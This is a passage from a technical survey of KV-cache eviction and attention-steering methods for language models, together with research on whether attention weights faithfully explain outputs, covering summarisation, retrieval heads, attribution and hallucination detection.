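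The "recent only" cache does much worse than a prompt with no examples, although it should still hold much of the question. On the three tasks with two possible answers, it scores close to chance. It probably does badly because it has lost the sink at the start of the text. Much of H2O's advantage over it may therefore come from keeping a few sinks rather than from choosing informative words.

H2O's tests included XSum and CNN/DailyMail. Zhang and colleagues report that LLaMA-13B on XSum and LLaMA-7B on CNN/DailyMail matched their full-cache scores with 20 percent of the cache, while scores for the "recent only" method collapsed at 60 percent. GPT-NeoX-20B gained 0.18 points on XSum. At first sight, these results are strong evidence that extreme summarisation doesn't need the low-attention tokens.

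H2O's XSum result shows that a model can summarise an article with a much smaller cache, but it doesn't show how much of the article itself the model can lose, because the prompt also contains worked examples. An average XSum article and its summary come to about 515 tokens, so a 2,048-token prompt, the length OPT was trained on, has room for about three examples and the article to be summarised. A fifth of that prompt is roughly 400 tokens, and the article has about 490, so H2O could drop the examples and keep most of the article. A salience mask, by contrast, hides nearly all of the article from the heads that use the mask. Each head in H2O also keeps its own selection of tokens, so a word that one head loses may survive in another.

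### SnapKV and the end of the prompt

H2O's totals include attention from every earlier token, most of which has nothing to do with the user's request. In *SnapKV*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) use only the attention from the end of the prompt, where the request often is. They found that the positions with high attention from the last 128 tokens of a prompt largely matched those the model attended to while writing its answer, and that the match held throughout the answer.

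SnapKV lets the model process the whole prompt and compresses the cache once, before the answer begins. In each head, it adds up the attention that the last 16 to 64 tokens of the prompt give to every earlier position. It then smooths these totals, for example by replacing each one with the highest total nearby, and keeps the positions with the highest smoothed totals, along with the last tokens themselves.

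Smoothing is used because a high-attention token is often useless without its low-attention neighbours. For example, Li and colleagues note that if the cache keeps only the country code of a phone number, the model may retrieve the code and make up the rest. They tested this on long lists in which each line pairs a name with a random five-digit number. With smoothing, Mistral-7B returned the right number for inputs of up to about 16,000 tokens, and it did significantly worse without smoothing. Li and colleagues suggest that attention tends to be higher at the start of an important passage and that the model then copies what follows.

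This is close to the test that Ma and colleagues never ran, in which tokens near a salient word become visible again. Low-attention neighbours can clearly hold something the output needs, but here they hold the rest of a number that the model has to copy, not context for interpreting other words. XSum summaries contain little copied text.

Li and colleagues also asked different questions about the same document and found that the important positions changed with the question. We therefore can't use a token's attention score to judge whether the token is important to the document in general.

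### Losses by type of task

Zhan and colleagues ran several eviction methods on the 16 tasks of LongBench, a benchmark of long texts, and deleted the same share of the cache each time. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B when SnapKV kept only 10 percent of the cache. In one condition, the question was already in the prompt when SnapKV chose what to keep, and in the other it arrived afterwards.

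| Task | Full cache | 10%, question known | 10%, question unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage retrieval | 100.0 | 99.5 | 54.5 |
| TriviaQA | 89.6 | 87.8 | 89.6 |
| MultiFieldQA (one document) | 54.6 | 53.9 | 23.4 |
| HotpotQA (several documents) | 59.5 | 57.1 | 43.2 |
| 2WikiMQA (several documents) | 51.0 | 44.4 | 23.4 |
| QMSum (summary that answers a question) | 25.2 | 23.9 | 19.8 |
| SAMSum (short dialogue summaries) | 44.8 | 42.5 | 42.8 |
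| GovReport (long report summaries) | 35.3 | 25.7 | 25.3 |
| Multi-News (summaries of several articles) | 27.0 | 19.6 | 20.0 |

SnapKV barely lowers the score for finding a passage when the question is included in the text it compresses. The score falls by nearly half when the question is added after compression, because SnapKV selects which tokens to keep without information about which passage will matter. TriviaQA scores barely change in either condition, possibly because the model memorized many of the answers during training.

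Scores on GovReport and Multi-News fall by about 27 percent whether or not the request is known. "Write a summary" doesn't single out any part of the text, so knowing the request hardly helps. With 40 percent of the cache and the request known, the GovReport score is still only 31.6, while the HotpotQA score recovers to 59.1. H2O shows the same pattern with 10 percent of the cache, scoring 26.4 on GovReport when the request is known and 25.4 when it isn't.

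Other kinds of summary lose little. Each QMSum query is about a particular topic in a meeting, so the task is more like question answering. The SAMSum prompts, like the H2O prompts, contain worked examples, most of which the model can ignore. How much of the source a summary has to cover seems to predict the damage better than whether the task is summarisation.

Li and colleagues' results also show the drop on GovReport, though they describe the losses in general as negligible. With 1,024 tokens in the cache and inputs averaging about 13,000, Mistral-7B's score on GovReport fell from 32.9 to 25.9. Its score on QMSum fell only from 24.3 to 23.8, and its score on passage retrieval rose from 87.0 to 88.6. The other three models they tested lost between 6.5 and 8.2 points on GovReport. When they gave H2O and SnapKV 4,096 tokens each, SnapKV was almost 6 points better on HotpotQA but less than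 1 point better on GovReport. Choosing tokens better helps much less when many of them matter than when few do.

Eviction does the most damage when the text states the needed information only once and the software can't tell where it is. Tasks that draw on the entire input can lose less, as results on RULER, a set of artificial long-context tasks, show. One RULER task asks which made-up words occur most often, so every part of the text is relevant. When the software kept 10 percent of the cache without knowing the question, Qwen-2.5-7B's score on this task fell from 76.3 to 57.1 on 4,000-token inputs. Its score on a task that asks for a single hidden fact fell from 100 to 19.2. A frequent word is still likely to be frequent in a sample of the text, but a fact that appears once is lost if the software deletes it.

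The GovReport result supports part of Ma and colleagues' argument, since low-attention tokens hold material a summary needs. But a long summary has to include many separate facts, and we can't tell from a drop in ROUGE whether the deleted tokens held some of those facts or only the supporting context that Ma and colleagues have in mind.

As with a cross-attention mask, the deletion happens after the model has processed the full text, so the remaining positions in the cache may still contain some information from the deleted ones.

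### Restoring a compact version of what was deleted

Zhan and colleagues' method, ResKV, is designed to restore both the content of the deleted tokens and their share of the softmax total without using more memory. It uses most of the cache for exact tokens and up to a fifth for summaries of the deleted ones. It makes each summary by grouping deleted tokens with similar keys and storing the group's average key, average value and size.

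The size matters because a group should get as much attention as its members would have had together. If a group has c tokens and the query gives its average key a score of a, the group's part of the softmax total is roughly

$$\sum_{p \in \text{group}} e^{a_p} \approx c\,e^{a}$$

ResKV does this by adding the logarithm of c to the group's score. Suppose one kept token has a score of 4 and 100 deleted tokens each have a score of 0. With the full cache, the kept token gets 35 percent of the attention. If the deleted tokens counted as a single token, the kept token would get 98 percent. The correction for group size brings it back to 35 percent.

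The approximation is good when the scores in a group are similar. If one deleted token has a score of 4 and another has 0, their true total is 55.6, but the formula gives 2e², or 14.8. The estimate is always too low when scores differ, so ResKV underestimates a group when one of its members suddenly becomes relevant. After heavy compression, a merged entry can also stand for as many as 200 tokens, which makes corrections based on the count unstable. *SelKV* therefore bases its correction on the attention the merged tokens had received.

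ResKV also has a gate that reduces the groups' scores when the query strongly matches one exact token. Otherwise, the averages would draw attention away from a token that the model should look up directly.

With the same amount of memory, ResKV raised the average LongBench score in all 32 comparisons that Zhan and colleagues highlight, with an average gain of 1.02 points. On RULER, it raised the score in 63 of 64 comparisons, with an average gain of 3.38 points. The RULER gains averaged 4.54 points when the question was unknown and 2.22 when it was known. These results for Llama-3.1-8B, with 10 percent of the cache and the question unknown, show that the gains vary greatly by task.

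| Task | Full cache | SnapKV | SnapKV with ResKV |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER: one hidden fact | 100.0 | 44.8 | 67.2 |
| RULER: tracking variables | 100.0 | 21.4 | 45.9 |
| HotpotQA | 59.5 | 43.2 | 46.3 |
| Passage retrieval | 100.0 | 54.5 | 55.0 |
| Multi-News | 27.0 | 20.0 | 20.9 |
| GovReport | 35.3 | 25.3 | 25.3 |
| QMSum | 25.2 | 19.8 | 19.7 |

Zhan and colleagues ran each experiment once, so the smallest differences mean little. The gains on RULER are far too large to dismiss, but the GovReport score regained none of the 10 points it had lost. If deletion harmed these summaries mainly by removing a diffuse background that the model averages over, a compact average of the deleted tokens should have helped. The summaries apparently need specific details, which averaging destroys. The evidence isn't conclusive, because ResKV gives the groups only a small part of the cache and leaves them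 out in heads where they don't seem to help.

### Attention that falls and later returns

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens of working before they answer, and a token can matter again long after the model has stopped attending to it. In one example from *LazyEviction* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model returns several times to the conditions stated in a maths problem. It also returns to its earlier intermediate results.

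For each token, LazyEviction records the longest gap so far between two moments when its attention weight passed a threshold. It makes deletions only every so many steps, and favours tokens whose current silence is short by their own standards. If a token was last active t steps ago and its longest gap is g, its score is

$$e^{-t/g} + \frac{1}{g}$$

Suppose two tokens were last active 40 steps ago. One has previously been inactive for as long as 100 steps, so its score is 0.68. The other had never been inactive for more than 10 steps before this gap, so its score is 0.12 and it is likely to be dropped first.

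The researchers tested a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on school-level problems (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH-500), with half the usual cache. TOVA deletes whichever token receives the least attention from the latest token, and RaaS tracks when each token last passed a threshold.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 74.7 | 62.0 |
| H2O | 62.2 | 56.0 |
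| TOVA | 66.3 | 56.2 |
| RaaS | 39.9 | 58.2 |
| LazyEviction | 72.7 | 60.4 |

H2O matched the full cache on multiple-choice questions while keeping only a fifth of it, but lost 12 points on GSM8K while keeping half. Dropping tokens evidently harms long reasoning much more. The ranking of the methods differs between benchmarks, though, since RaaS is by far the worst on GSM8K but second best on MATH-500.

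Zhang and colleagues also report that over 90 percent of tokens become important again after a gap, but this figure depends on a very low threshold for importance. Their example is 0.0001, while attention spread evenly over a text of 8,000 tokens would give each token 0.000125. Many of these "important" tokens may have received less attention than average. The accuracy figures are better evidence that some returning tokens matter.

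Liao and colleagues found similar changes in attention when they divided the last 512 tokens of a model's reasoning into four windows and listed the tokens with the most attention in each. The last window's list differed from the earlier ones, especially when the lists were short. When each list contained 55 percent of the tokens, the three earlier lists together covered almost 95 percent of the last one, only slightly more than the roughly 91 percent that three random lists of that length would cover. They take this overlap as a sign that nearly every important token has been important before. Their practical result is more convincing. A score that combines past and present attention improved accuracy by nearly 20 percent on one set of competition problems when the cache had room for only 512 tokens.

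In both cases, a reader relying on a heat map for a single step, or even for a short stretch of text, would have misjudged which tokens the model needed.

Some researchers think attention also misses tokens whose influence passes through other tokens. Kim and Park (2026), in *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, score tokens with a version of PageRank, the algorithm that ranks web pages by their links. The scores are based on a random walk that starts at a recent token, repeatedly jumps to another token with a probability equal to the attention weight, and sometimes starts again. Tokens the walk visits often get high scores. In an analysis of one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, these scores predicted later attention better than current attention did, and deleting tokens based on them changed the model's output less.

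The benefit isn't consistent across models. With 90 percent of the cache deleted, the main version of the method beat SnapKV's LongBench average by 3.7 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5 on Qwen3-8B, but was 1.5 points worse on Gemma-3-12B. The rationale is also doubtful for a prompt the model has already processed, because deleting a token from the cache doesn't undo its influence on other tokens' hidden states. The PageRank scores may work simply because they are a smoother forecast of where attention will go next.

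### Which heads lose their tokens

The damage also depends on which heads lose tokens. In *SGD-KV*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that help with summarising. They joined short documents from six datasets, including XSum and CNN/DailyMail, into long texts, then had a model count the separate parts of each text and list keywords for each part. A head scored highly if, while the model wrote a keyword, the head attended strongly to the same word in the right part of the source.

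This test finds heads that locate words to repeat them. It doesn't count attention to "girl" when the model writes "child", a limitation it shares with Cao and Wang's salience labels. The top fifth of these "summarization heads" also overlaps substantially with the heads that other researchers identified through retrieval tasks.

SGD-KV gives each head a share of the cache proportional to its score. Liu and colleagues tested it with a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained further, on MRCR, which requires a model to retrieve information from long conversations.

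| Cache | Share kept | 64,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100% | 95.0 | 88.6 |
| More for high-scoring heads | 25% | 85.1 | 83.3 |
| More for low-scoring heads | about 75% | 11.3 | 8.6 |

In the last row, they reversed the allocation, so a head that would have kept 10 percent of its tokens kept 90 percent. The model had three times as much cache in total, yet it failed almost completely. The number of deleted tokens is therefore a poor predictor of the harm. If the heads that Cao and Wang masked on XSum did little retrieval, masking most of the article in those heads could have had little effect.

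Low-scoring heads were also useful. When Liu and colleagues moved the extra cache from every head with a below-average score to the other heads, accuracy stayed about the same at 64,000 tokens but fell from 83.3 to 70.0 at 256,000.

Despite the name, they didn't measure the quality of summaries. The closest test is on ETHIC, the benchmark whose tasks need about 91 percent of the input. Qwen3-32B averaged 28.4 on three of its task types with a quarter of the cache, compared with 28.5 with the full cache. Dropping the rest of the cache apparently did little harm, but the full-cache score was so low that it had little room to fall. Liu and colleagues suggest that the methods differed so little on ETHIC because of the models' limits.

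### Turning attention down on purpose

Attention steering changes a model's attention weights to influence its behavior, but doesn't save memory. In *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023), Qingru Zhang, Chandan Singh and colleagues introduced PASTA. A user marks part of a prompt, such as an instruction that the model keeps failing to follow. In selected attention heads, PASTA multiplies the attention weights of unmarked tokens by 0.01, then rescales all the weights to sum to 1.

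A factor that small is almost a mask. In the earlier calculation, unmarked text dropped from 90 percent of a head's attention to 8 percent. PASTA limits the damage by steering only some heads. To choose them, the researchers steered one head at a time on small samples from several tasks and kept the heads that helped across tasks. They report an average accuracy improvement of 22 percent for LLaMA-7B.

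On a task that required answers in a particular format, steering every head left the model worse off than no steering. The researchers suggest that it amplified the marked text at the expense of other information the model needed. This explanation resembles Ma and colleagues' argument about lost context, and it has some support here because the harm appeared when no head could attend normally. It remains tentative because steering also takes attention away from sinks, which could disrupt a model even if the unmarked words held nothing useful.

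Later methods change who chooses the tokens or how strongly to favour them. *LLMSteer* (Gu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) doesn't need the user to mark tokens. The model processes the same text under two different opening prompts, and the method gives more weight to tokens that receive high attention both times. Since the choice doesn't depend on a question, the software can store and reuse the result. The weakness is that important tokens differ from question to question, as SnapKV's results show.

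*Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) sets a target for the marked text's share of attention and raises that share only when it falls below the target. With a target of 30 percent, the unmarked text would keep 70 percent, compared with 8 percent in the PASTA example. This should be safer for a task such as summarisation, where the model needs the rest of the text. However, Dangal and Shakya raised the weights of function tokens and found that more attention isn't always useful.

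### Learning what to drop

All of these methods drop or weaken tokens in a model that learned with full attention. In *Selective Attention Improves Transformer* (2024), Leviathan, Kalman and Matias instead let the model learn what to drop during training. Each token can mark earlier tokens as no longer needed. The model adds up these marks and subtracts the total from the attention scores that all later tokens give to the marked token. For example, if a program sets a variable to 1 and then to 2, the second line can suppress the first. The marks come from an existing attention head, so the method adds no parameters.

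Models trained this way predicted text about as well as ordinary transformers with roughly twice as many heads and parameters in their attention layers. Deleting the suppressed tokens also cut the memory that attention needs. For models with 100 million parameters and a context of 2,048 tokens, it fell by a factor of 47, with no loss in prediction compared with an ordinary transformer.

Dropping tokens may help here because of two differences from eviction. First, the model chooses which tokens to suppress, and it can base that choice on a token's content rather than on how little attention the token has received so far. Second, the model was trained with tokens missing, so it can move useful information to other positions before it suppresses the original token. BART had no chance to learn to do this under Cao and Wang's masks.

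Liao and colleagues ran a smaller test of the second difference. They trained reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, while deleting tokens from the cache. With a reduced cache, these models did significantly better than models trained the same way with a full cache.

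## When attention weights mislead as explanations, and when they inform

Cache eviction uses attention weights to predict which tokens a model can do without. People usually make a stronger claim when they read an attention heat map as the reason for a particular output. In 2019 several groups tested that reading on text classifiers, and the results were mostly discouraging. Later work on language models has had better results, mainly because it treats attention heads separately and checks them against removal tests.

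### Agreement and uniqueness

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should give a different prediction. They tested models with a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes the text in both directions, followed by a single attention step. The tasks were classifying texts, answering questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

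To test agreement, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient and by the effect of leaving each word out. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. A τ of 0.37 means two rankings put just over two thirds of word pairs in the same order. The last column of the table is for a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention step. Ranges in the table cover the different classes in a dataset.

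| Task | Weights and gradients | Weights and leave-one-out | Weights and gradients, words processed separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

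Most words in a text are irrelevant, and the arbitrary order of irrelevant words could lower τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but note that the same noise should also affect the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores. That agreement was on average more than 0.2 higher than the agreement between attention weights and leave-one-out scores. They also concede that weights might agree with the other measures on the few most important words.

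The other measures aren't a reliable standard either. *Order in the Court* (2021) describes explanation methods in general as prone to disagreement, and leave-one-out scores miss facts that a text repeats. A low τ therefore doesn't show which ranking is wrong. The contrast with the simpler model is more informative. Some of the higher agreement in that model is automatic, because a word's gradient is proportional to its attention weight. But agreement with leave-one-out scores also rose, by about 0.375 on average, which suggests that much of the disagreement arises because the recurrent encoder mixes information from different words.

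Jain and Wallace tested whether different attention weights could give the same prediction by changing only those weights and keeping the rest of the model fixed. In one negative film review, the model put a high weight on "waste". They found other weights that favoured "was" and gave the same prediction, a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Shuffling the original weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Across the datasets, they could often find weights that were almost as different from the originals as possible but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). This was only slightly harder when the model put most of its attention on one word.

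The diabetes notes were an exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing the weights usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words in the note revealed the diagnosis.

The way attention is computed suggests why the weights so often didn't matter. If the encoder has spread the same information to every position, the vectors are nearly alike, and any weighted average of them is nearly the same. "Waste" may well have determined the prediction in the film review, but by the attention step, the model could also have got that information from the vector at "was".

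### Removing the highest weights first

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set a lower standard by asking only whether a weight shows how much its vector matters, regardless of which word the vector came from. They set chosen weights in the final attention layer to zero and rescaled the rest. Cao and Wang's mask does the same, but Serrano and Smith's classifiers receive the text only through that layer, so no other head can make up for the loss.

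The classifiers predicted the topic of Yahoo questions or the star rating of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Zeroing the highest attention weight usually changed the output probabilities more than zeroing a random one, but even when the two weights differed by 0.4, their effects were often nearly equal. In the vast majority of cases, zeroing the highest weight did not change the classifier's decision.

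Serrano and Smith then zeroed weights one at a time, largest first, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few steps. Ranking by weight usually took fewer steps than a random order, but often many more than ranking by gradient. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer steps on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. Many decisions changed only after most of the weights had been zeroed, so the classifier could still reach its decision from items with tiny weights. Low-weight tokens were therefore collectively important, as the earlier arithmetic for a diffuse head suggested.

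The encoder again made a large difference. Decisions were hard to change with a recurrent encoder, which can carry information across the whole text. They changed much sooner with an encoder that combined each word only with its close neighbours, and sooner still with no encoder. Without an encoder, ranking by weight was about as good as ranking by gradient, or better.

### An explanation or the only explanation

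Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the finding that attention weights agree poorly with other measures, but they object to the uniqueness test. A model computes its attention weights with parameters trained jointly with the rest of the model, so weights that a researcher inserts by hand, separately for each text, don't belong to any working model. They also argue that a second explanation for a prediction doesn't make the first one false.

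"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes four stricter tests and runs them on LSTM classifiers with two classes. The first checks whether a task needs attention at all, by training a model with equal weights on every word. Its F1 score (a measure of accuracy) fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes notes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles. Where equal weights do just as well, other weights can be expected to give the same prediction too, so the authors dropped the two news datasets.

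The second test measures how much attention weights ordinarily vary by training the same model from eight random starting points. On short film-review sentences (SST), the weights stayed surprisingly similar. On hospital notes for patients without diabetes, they varied a lot between runs, so the very different weights Jain and Wallace found there are less impressive.

For the third test, they fed the LSTM's weights to a simple model that processes each word on its own. Arbitrary weights shouldn't help this model. For the fourth, they trained a complete "adversary" model to imitate the LSTM's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible from the LSTM's, then gave the adversary's weights to the simple model too. The table shows the simple model's F1 scores.

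| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model performed better with the LSTM's attention weights than with the weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights do pick out useful words. But a word can be useful for the task even if the LSTM did not rely on it.

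The adversary scored 0.905 on IMDB, matching the ordinary LSTM, although its attention weights were poor guides for the simple model. A model can therefore classify reviews accurately while its heat map highlights unhelpful words. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that such models exist and that this should worry anyone looking for a single faithful explanation. But they found that changing the attention weights across a whole model makes it imitate the original predictions less accurately than Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search suggested.

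They conclude that the answer depends on whether an explanation has to be faithful or only plausible. Attention may not be useful either. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) reports extensive experiments in which attention-based explanations did not improve people's understanding of a model.

### From classifiers to summarisers

All three studies leave out models that generate text. Jain and Wallace leave such tasks for later work, and Serrano and Smith warn that multi-head attention could behave differently. A transformer also has many routes from the source to the output, whereas these classifiers had one. We therefore can't use the correlations and step counts to judge how reliable BART's attention is.

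The lack of uniqueness does carry over, at least in principle. An average IMDB review in these experiments has 179 tokens. New weights leave a two-class prediction unchanged if they sum to 1 and produce the same single score. These two equations still let the weights vary in 177 independent ways.

Changing a transformer head's attention weights without changing its output is harder, because the output is a whole vector. In the original transformer, that vector had 64 numbers, so the new weights must satisfy 65 equations, one for each number and one to keep the weights summing to 1. But an average XSum article has 489 tokens, which still leaves at least 424 independent ways to adjust the weights slightly without changing the output. *Order in the Court* lists a method that corrects for this among the proposed repairs to attention-based explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies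 here too, since the trained model might never make such adjustments.

BART's encoder also mixes information from different words before cross-attention, but Xu and Durrett found that its last-layer attention was only somewhat worse than gradients at ranking sentences. The classifier results may therefore understate how useful attention is for some purposes.

The task may matter as much as the architecture. Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization*, describe a comparison of tasks which found that attention can help interpret translation models, where it plays a major role, but not text classification models. Summarisation is harder to classify because a summariser needs attention to access the article, but a summary word often has no single matching source word.

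### Specialised heads that a summariser can lose

Baan and colleagues studied the same two small CNN/DailyMail summarisers as in their earlier paper. In one of them, a cross-attention head seemed to pick out locations. On average, this head gave about 30 percent of its attention to names of people, places and organisations, which make up about 10 percent of an article's tokens. It clearly favoured names, but most of its attention still went to other words. In their earlier paper, they also show a head that usually favours names failing to do so on an article about a craze for butter cookies in Hong Kong.

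The other summariser, trained from a different random start, had no location head. The two models had almost the same average ROUGE-1, 38.76 and 38.81, but their scores on the same article differed by about eight points on average. Baan and colleagues suggest that the heads' different specialisations explain part of this difference. A head's apparent role may therefore be specific to one training run.

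They next switched off one head at a time. Only removing the head that the model had learned to use for copying words significantly changed ROUGE-1. Then they let the model learn which heads to shut down while it continued training. It shut down 34 of its 64 encoder and cross-attention heads, including the location head, and ROUGE-1 fell only from 38.76 to 38.67. All the heads that attend to neighbouring positions stayed active.

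This doesn't prove that the location head did nothing. After the pruning, switching off any one of six remaining heads did significant damage, so other heads had probably been compensating for one another before. ROUGE is also not very sensitive to wrong place names, because one such error in a 56-token summary lowers ROUGE-1 by less than two points, and many summaries contain few place names.

Baan and colleagues proposed a more direct test but left it for future work. They would move the location head's attention to people's names and see whether people replaced places in the summary. This would test what the head contributes, not just whether the summary gets worse without it.

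Sharper heat maps did not settle whether attention weights explain a model's output. Baan and colleagues replaced softmax with sparsemax, which can give a weight of exactly zero. In the encoder, 97 percent of the weights became zero with almost no loss of ROUGE. When they also used sparsemax in most of the decoder, heads specialised more clearly, and nine of them now mattered individually. Yet the model could then do without 43 of its 64 heads, more than before. The sharper patterns were easier to read, but most of the heads with a clear preference for certain kinds of word were pruned.

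### Heads that copy

Copying is the easiest case to check, because the word in the output should match the word that receives the attention. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hid a sentence in a long, irrelevant text and asked decoder-only models to repeat it. As a model wrote each token of the sentence, the researchers checked whether a head's highest attention weight was on that same token in the hidden sentence. The head's retrieval score is the share of tokens for which this was true.

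Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model. They call heads that scored above 0.1 retrieval heads. Only 3 to 6 percent of heads qualified, and between 45 and 73 percent scored zero.

They then masked these heads on new examples. Masking the top 50, about 5 percent of all heads, lowered every model's score on the hidden-sentence test to below 50, while masking random heads did much less harm. Masking retrieval heads also lowered the F1 score on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1 percent. Masking them made little difference when a model answered general questions directly, without writing out its reasoning, presumably because the answers came from training.

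The attention of retrieval heads can also show when a model isn't retrieving information from its input. When a model made up an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the input, the usual attention sink.

Two studies from 2026 use a stricter control. They compare retrieval heads with the same number of other heads from the same layers, because some layers may be more sensitive than others to any kind of damage. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) selected heads on one set of inputs and tested them on another, using Qwen and Gemma models. Removing the selected heads harmed the models' ability to produce the next item more than removing other heads from the same layers did.

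*Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) applied such tests to Qwen3-VL-8B, which processes both images and text. Masking its 58 strongest retrieval heads, about 5 percent of its heads, caused severe failures at every length tested. When the researchers masked the heads they had found with inputs of about 8,000 tokens, accuracy on inputs of more than 100,000 tokens fell to 9.1 percent for text and to zero for images.

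A fixed list of heads can still mislead. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) reports that the heads that retrieve information change from step to step. Its method finds the active heads at each step, takes the positions they attend to most, and leaves a window of text around each position visible. It therefore also keeps neighbouring tokens that receive little attention, much as SnapKV does.

The way these studies identify the heads is a larger problem for XSum. Like the test in *SGD-KV*, the retrieval score counts only matching words. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) warns that a score for strict copying can miss heads that support paraphrase or reasoning, and cites evidence that heads chosen for copying are less useful in other domains. Retrieval scores therefore don't measure how a model produces the many XSum summary words that aren't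 in the article.

### Learning which heads to trust

A method called AT2 avoids the need to define copying. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give every head a coefficient that reflects how well its attention predicts the results of removal tests. The importance of a piece of text s is then

$$\text{score}(s)=\sum_h \theta_h\,a_h(s)$$

where a_h(s) is the total attention that head h gives to the tokens in s, averaged over the tokens of the output, and θ_h is the head's coefficient.

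To find the coefficients, they hide each source token with a probability of one half, using an attention mask in every layer and head, and measure how likely the original output still is. They repeat this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples and fit the coefficients so that the scores of the visible tokens predict this likelihood. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but explaining a new output afterwards requires only its attention weights.

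An invented example with three heads shows how a good coefficient can correct a misleading average. The output is a statement that a rail strike is over. One source sentence reports this, and another describes the weather.

| | Strike sentence | Weather sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in head 1 (coefficient 2.0) | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Attention in head 2 (coefficient 0.1) | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Attention in head 3 (coefficient 0) | 0.05 | 0.20 |
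| Plain average | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Learned score | 0.61 | 0.09 |

In a real example from the paper, Phi-3.5-mini answers a question about a kicker's field goals in an American football game. The head that attends most to the three distances in the answer is easy to spot by eye, but two other heads attend to seemingly unrelated parts of the game report. Averaging attention over all the heads gives the highest score to a token that seems arbitrary.

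Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with four datasets, including CNN/DailyMail. They measured how much the probability of the output fell after they removed the five highest-scoring pieces of text, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 consistently beat plain averaging and gradients on both measures. It did about as well as ContextCite's approach, which needs at least 32 extra runs for every output. Plain averaging was especially poor on Phi-3.5-mini.

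Coefficients from a general set of instructions worked about as well as ones from the task itself, so a model's useful heads seem fairly stable across tasks. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) extends the idea to images, using every head's attention to predict what would happen if the model couldn't attend to a region.

These results answer part of the 2019 criticism. Attention can agree well with removal tests in a modern language model, provided that something other than the attention itself determines which heads count. But the researchers both train and evaluate AT2 with removal tests, so it shares their weaknesses. For instance, because AT2's scores are additive, they can't fully capture facts that a text repeats.

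Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 to delete unimportant passages, which improved answers on HotpotQA. Most passages in that dataset aren't needed to answer the question, so the result gives no reason to delete parts of an XSum article.

### Attention as a sign of unsupported content

The best evidence on XSum comes from a method that doesn't try to say which source words the model used. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, use attention to predict whether the source supports what a model is writing. For each head and each new token, they compute the lookback ratio:

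$$\text{ratio}=\frac{A_{\text{source}}}{A_{\text{source}}+A_{\text{new}}}$$

A_source is the average attention weight on a source token, and A_new is the average weight on a token the model has already generated. Suppose a head places 0.8 of its attention weight on a 400-token article and 0.2 on the 20 summary tokens generated so far. The averages are 0.002 and 0.01, so the ratio A_source / (A_source + A_new) is 0.17. If the article's share falls to 0.4, the ratio drops to 0.03.

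A linear classifier takes the ratios from all 1,024 heads of Llama-2-7B-Chat and predicts whether a passage is supported. Chuang and colleagues trained it on summaries and answers in which GPT-4o had marked unsupported passages. People agreed with GPT-4o's labels 97 percent of the time on a sample of 70 summaries.

After training on answers to questions, the lookback classifier had an AUROC of 85.3 on CNN/DailyMail summaries, meaning it rated a random supported passage above a random unsupported one 85.3 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50. Classifiers that used the model's hidden states scored between 79.4 and 83.6. When the classifiers were trained on summaries and tested on answers, the best hidden-state classifier scored 84.7 and the lookback classifier 82.0. All the methods did much worse when they had to judge fixed blocks of eight tokens without knowing where a passage began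 or ended, with the lookback classifier scoring about 66.

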